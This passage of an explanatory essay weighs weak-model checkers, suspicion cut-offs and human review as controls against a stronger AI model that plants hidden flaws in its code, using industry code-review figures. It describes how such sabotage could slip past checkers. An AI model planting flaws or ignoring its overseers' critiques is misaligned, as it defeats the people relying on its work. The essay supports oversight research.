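Most of this evidence concerns verdicts on short answers, and Goel and colleagues point out that they found a correlation without establishing its cause. The checker's resemblance to the writer also matters more for honest mistakes than for planted flaws. A checker may overlook an honest mistake because it misunderstands the problem in the same way as the writer, whereas a writer that plants a flaw may understand the problem.

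### Can a weak checker still help?

However, a checker wouldn't need to match the writer if checking were easier than solving. Pandit and colleagues looked for this in their olympiad data by having GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 check their own solutions. For nearly every problem, the share of steps that a model judged correctly was higher than the share it had written correctly. They conclude that checkers may not have to be as powerful as the best writers.

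The comparison is less demanding than it sounds, because a checker that approved every step would judge exactly as many steps correctly as the writer got right. A checker does better than that if it catches more wrong steps than it rejects correct ones, even if it misses most of the mistakes. Pandit and colleagues also made this comparison only for models checking their own work. Among the separate checkers, the weak ones missed most of the mistakes, much as McAleese and colleagues' small classifiers did poorly with planted bugs.

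Weak models may be more useful as advisers than as judges. In a 2026 workshop paper, *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues had a strong model answer a question, a weak model comment on the answer, and the strong model revise it. The weak model could, for example, suggest checking a boundary case, without having to find every error or know the right answer.

The table shows the share of problems solved in one attempt and the share solved at least once in 16 attempts. Phi-4-mini (3.8 billion parameters) advised Phi-4 (14 billion) on the science questions and the instructions, and Qwen3-1.7B advised Qwen3-8B on the competition mathematics.

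| Task | One attempt, alone | One attempt, with critique | 16 attempts, alone | 16 attempts, with critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science | 50.5% | 52.0% | 83.8% | 90.4% |
| Following instructions | 61.6% | 72.1% | 77.8% | 90.8% |
| Competition mathematics | 71.7% | 75.0% | 86.7% | 90.0% |

On its own, Qwen3-1.7B solved 40 per cent of the mathematics problems in one attempt, and it helped a model that was much better at them improve from 71.7 to 75.0 per cent. But there were only 60 problems, so the gain was two more solved.

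It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the critiques, because Jin and colleagues did not test revision without critiques. Their results suggest that revision alone may account for much of the gain on instructions. When they reused critiques that had turned right answers into wrong ones, the strong model still succeeded on 88.0 per cent of those tasks within 16 attempts, compared with 77.8 per cent without critique or revision.

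On the science questions, the content of the critique mattered more. With four attempts, the strong model solved 74.8 per cent alone, 77.3 per cent with ordinary critiques and 68.2 per cent with the harmful ones. Harmful critiques from a weak checker can make a strong writer perform worse than it would with no critiques.

Jin and colleagues also trained strong models on the critiques, keeping only those that led to a correct revision. This filtering required knowing the right answers, so the weak critic was not the only source of supervision. Average accuracy on held-out science questions rose from 38.2 per cent to a peak of 42.7, then fell to 39.3 by the end of training.

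All these gains depend on the strong model trying to use the advice. GPT-3.5's comments might help GPT-4 fix a bug GPT-4 had overlooked, but if GPT-4 had planted the bug, it could ignore the comments.

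## What does checking cost in useful work?

A team that suspects GPT-4 of planting flaws in its code could have GPT-3.5 write every program instead. This would remove that risk, but the team would lose the programs that only GPT-4 can write. On the 166 LeetCode questions in OpenAI's tests, GPT-3.5 solved 12 per cent and GPT-4 solved 33 per cent, so the team would have got nearly two-thirds fewer correct programs. If the team used GPT-4's programs unchecked, it would get all the correct ones, along with any planted flaws.

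Checking is a compromise between these extremes. *Usefulness* means the share of tasks for which the team gets a correct program, and *safety* means the probability that it gets no planted flaw. Stricter checking usually raises safety but lowers usefulness, because it also stops some correct programs.

### The cost of a stricter cut-off

In a hypothetical example, the stronger model writes 1,000 programs, 70 per cent of them correct, and the team withholds every program whose suspicion score is above a cut-off. If the scores are unrelated to correctness, 70 per cent of the withheld programs are correct too. Flagging 1 per cent of the programs withholds 10, including 7 correct ones, so usefulness falls by 0.7 percentage points to 69.3 per cent. If the team lowers the cut-off until the checker flags 10 per cent, it withholds 70 correct programs and usefulness falls by 7 percentage points.

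The loss is smaller if the checker can recognise honest mistakes. If only 35 per cent of the flagged programs are correct, flagging 10 per cent of all programs lowers usefulness by 3.5 points. But a checker that flags most of what it reads withholds a lot of useful work. If it rejected correct programs as often as GPT-4o did on HumanEval when it had to explain its verdicts, it would withhold about 410 of the 700 correct programs here, and usefulness would fall to 29 per cent.

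The team can recover part of the loss by using the weaker model's program whenever it withholds the stronger model's. If the weaker model solves 30 per cent of those tasks, flagging 10 per cent lowers the share of tasks solved by 4 percentage points instead of 7. If the checker flags everything, the weaker model writes every program, as in the first extreme.

Software companies face a similar choice. According to Meta, some of its teams used to bar engineers from changing large parts of the code during sensitive periods, such as the holiday shopping week, which reduced faults but also stopped useful work. Meta now uses a risk model, a later version of the work by Abreu and colleagues, to stop only the riskiest changes. Mockus and Abreu (2025) report in *Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale* that the model held back 16 per cent of changes in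 the winter of 2023. Engineers made 42 per cent more changes than in the previous year, and outages fell by 52 per cent. Other things may also have changed between the two years, so the model may not account for all of the improvement.

### The cost of human time

If people read the flagged programs, they can release the sound ones, so the team spends time on review instead of losing those programs. The median time per program in the study by McAleese and colleagues was about 50 minutes. At that rate, 10 checks take over 8 hours and 100 take over 83, about two working weeks for one person. Reading all 1,000 programs would take about 833 hours.

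Faster checks save time, but reviewers may miss more flaws. In *uReview*, a paper on an automated code reviewer at Uber, Choudhary, Mahajan and Bond (2025) estimate that a second human reviewer would need 10 minutes per change to look for the kinds of problem the tool reports. At that rate, 100 checks would take about 17 hours. Finding a deliberately hidden flaw would probably take more than 10 minutes.

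Checking can also delay work. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) reports that the median wait for a first review on the company's internal projects was often several hours. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) gives averages of about 20 minutes and $15 to $25 per automated review. Checking an APPS solution with GPT-3.5 would cost far less, because APPS solutions are much shorter than most changes to commercial software and GPT-3.5 is a small, old model.

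Extra human review can add little reviewing time if it is limited to a few risky changes. Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues ran a randomised trial at Meta on over 15,000 changes from the riskiest 5 per cent, reported in *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*. Some of these changes got an additional reviewer and a warning that the author could bypass by giving a reason. Reviewing time rose by 0.45 per cent, and the share of changes that ended up below the high-risk threshold rose by 9.56 per cent. But the threshold uses the risk model's own scores, so this result doesn't show that the changes caused fewer faults.

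### Putting a price on a missed flaw

Usefulness is an average, so with 1,000 tasks, each correct program that the team withholds lowers it by a tenth of a percentage point. But a single planted flaw that gets through is a safety failure, however good the other 999 programs are.

A team can measure usefulness by counting correct programs in its ordinary work, but to estimate safety it has to assume how many flaws the writer would plant and of what kind. The cautious assumption is that the writer would choose the kind the checks catch least often. In the earlier example with obvious and subtle flaws, that means using the 1.5 per cent catch rate for subtle flaws instead of the average.

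Suppose that one of the 1,000 programs has a planted flaw, and that the team is choosing between two cut-offs with these invented results:

| Programs withheld | Correct programs delivered | Probability of stopping the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 693 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 630 | 0.6 |

The stricter cut-off loses 63 more correct programs and raises the probability of stopping the flaw by 0.3. Neither option is better on both counts, so the team can't rank them without deciding how much a missed flaw matters. Adding the two percentages would hide that decision, because it treats one percentage point of usefulness as worth the same as one percentage point of safety.

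Let *H* be the harm from delivering the flaw, measured in correct programs. The stricter cut-off is better if 0.3*H* > 63, or *H* > 210. If only one batch in 100 contains a planted flaw, *H* must be more than 21,000. A team writing practice exercises and a team writing banking software could therefore agree on all the measurements and still choose different cut-offs. The loss of useful work made no difference in the earlier comparison of checkers only because the number of checks was fixed.

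Another approach is to set a minimum level of safety and then get as much useful work as possible. Meta describes a central problem of software engineering as maximising the rate of innovation subject to a reliability threshold. The team in the example has to use the stricter cut-off if it requires at least a 50 per cent chance of stopping the flaw, but the looser one is better if 25 per cent is enough. The team doesn't have to put a value on stopping the flaw, but someone still has to choose the threshold.

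Trębacz and colleagues, who developed OpenAI's automated code reviewer, do put the costs into a formula. They want the reviewer to report findings that maximise

*P*(correct) × cost saved − cost of human verification − *P*(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

If verifying a finding takes 10 minutes, a false alarm wastes another 20 and a correct finding saves 100, then a finding is worth reporting when it has more than a 25 per cent chance of being correct. If a correct finding saves 10,000 minutes, a 0.3 per cent chance is enough. A reviewer tuned to avoid bothering people about everyday bugs may therefore report too few findings when the concern is a rare and very harmful planted flaw.

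### Published figures from automated code review

Software companies have mostly chosen to limit false alarms, even if their reviewers miss more bugs. McAleese and colleagues found the same trade-off in longer critiques, which caught more bugs but contained more false claims. Trębacz and colleagues accepted a somewhat lower catch rate because, they write, people bypass a slow or noisy system. They prefer the opposite balance for checkers used to train models, because no developer has to read the false alarms. At Uber, Choudhary and colleagues hide low-confidence comments and whole categories of comment that developers have found unhelpful.

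Most published figures therefore measure either precision, here the share of comments that are right, or how developers responded. *BitsAI-CR* (2025) describes a system in which one model looks for breaches of 219 review rules and a second model filters its findings. *Impact of LLM-based Review Comment Generation in Practice* (2024) reports an earlier trial at the browser maker Mozilla and the games company Ubisoft. *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (2026) cites a result for Google's AutoCommenter, which checks code against the company's written guidelines.

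| Source | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Impact of LLM-based Review Comment Generation in Practice* | Comments that reviewers accepted | 8.1% at Mozilla, 7.2% at Ubisoft |
| *BitsAI-CR* | Precision, at its peak | 75.0% |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Comments that engineers rated useful | 75% |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Comments that authors addressed | 65% |
| Trębacz and colleagues | Comments that led to a code change | 52.7% |
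| Anthropic | Findings that engineers marked incorrect | Under 1% |
| *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production*, on Google | Comments that authors resolved | About 40% |

These figures measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the systems. A developer may ignore a correct comment about a minor problem, or make a harmless change to satisfy a mistaken one. Anthropic's figure leaves out false findings that nobody marked. Uber's system runs five more times on the final code, and a comment counts as addressed if none of those runs produces a similar comment. A false comment that the system made only once, by chance, would therefore also count as addressed. Uber reports that developers accepted and addressed only 51 per cent of human comments, but that figure comes from internal audits, so the comparison with 65 per cent is rough.

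The table doesn't show what share of the bugs was caught. A reviewer that made one correct comment and missed a hundred bugs would have perfect precision. And when a team reads 10 programs to find one planted flaw, precision can't be high, because at least nine of the programs don't contain it.

Sashiko, an automated reviewer for the Linux kernel, has a published catch rate of 53.6 per cent when using Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its developers tested it on bugs identified from the 1,000 most recent kernel changes labelled as fixes. From limited manual checks, they estimated that its false positive rate was within 20 per cent. Human reviewers had missed every bug in the test, so Sashiko can catch bugs that people miss. The test doesn't show that Sashiko is better than people overall, because it leaves out the bugs that people caught.

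Researchers outside these companies have found less encouraging results. Chowdhury and Ferdous (2026), in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, cite a large analysis in which developers addressed 60 per cent of human comments but only 0.9 to 19.2 per cent of comments from automated reviewers. In their own GitHub data, projects accepted 45 per cent of the 281 changes that had comments only from automated reviewers, compared with 68 per cent of the 1,176 with comments only from people. Chowdhury and Ferdous judged, mainly by keywords, that at most 30 per cent of the comments raised a substantial problem in 59 of the 98 rejected or abandoned changes in the automated group. They think this noise contributed to the failures, but they did not examine the comments on accepted changes. People may also have paid less attention to changes they had no interest in accepting.

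Nearly all this evidence is about honest mistakes. One exception is from Datadog, a monitoring software company that uses a model to scan code changes for malicious code. Datadog reports that the scanner detected every malicious change in its dataset that was linked to known attacks on npm, a public collection of JavaScript packages, with minimal false positives. One of its examples hides what the code does in an encoded block of text, which is itself suspicious, but a planted flaw in an APPS solution could be a single wrong comparison that looks like an ordinary slip.

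### When code grows faster than review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened to code review at a software company that wanted its engineers to produce more using AI. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling completed code changes per engineer within a year. The study covers 196,212 changes by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

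Active developers went from an average of 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The total number of changes rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to handle. The company relied increasingly on automated review:

| Share of changes with | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
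| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The total number of changes tripled, and the share that no other person reviewed rose from 11 to 32 per cent. People still reviewed more changes than before, but the number without such review rose about ninefold. Human review also still caused delays. Changes labelled as written by AI took about 20 per cent longer to get from their first human review to completion than other changes of similar size by the same authors.

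Human review has also declined elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined between 54,000 and 162,000 completed changes per quarter. People reviewed about 80 per cent of the changes with no sign of AI use, and the rate for AI-assisted changes was typically about 8 percentage points lower. That gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor. Human comments per 1,000 lines of code fell by about half from their early 2024 level, both for changes with signs of AI use and for those without.

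Automation can also widen coverage. After Anthropic introduced its automated reviewer, the share of code changes with substantial review comments rose from 16 to 54 per cent. A person still has to approve each change. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) conclude that automation guided by risk can ease the review bottleneck at Meta without making the company's live software less safe during a gradual rollout.

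He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality either. The share of changes that reversed earlier ones fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. They caution that these measures miss many defects and that one company with generous AI budgets may not be typical. The measures are even weaker evidence about planted flaws, because developers reverse or repair a change only after someone notices a problem, and a well-hidden flaw could go unnoticed for years.
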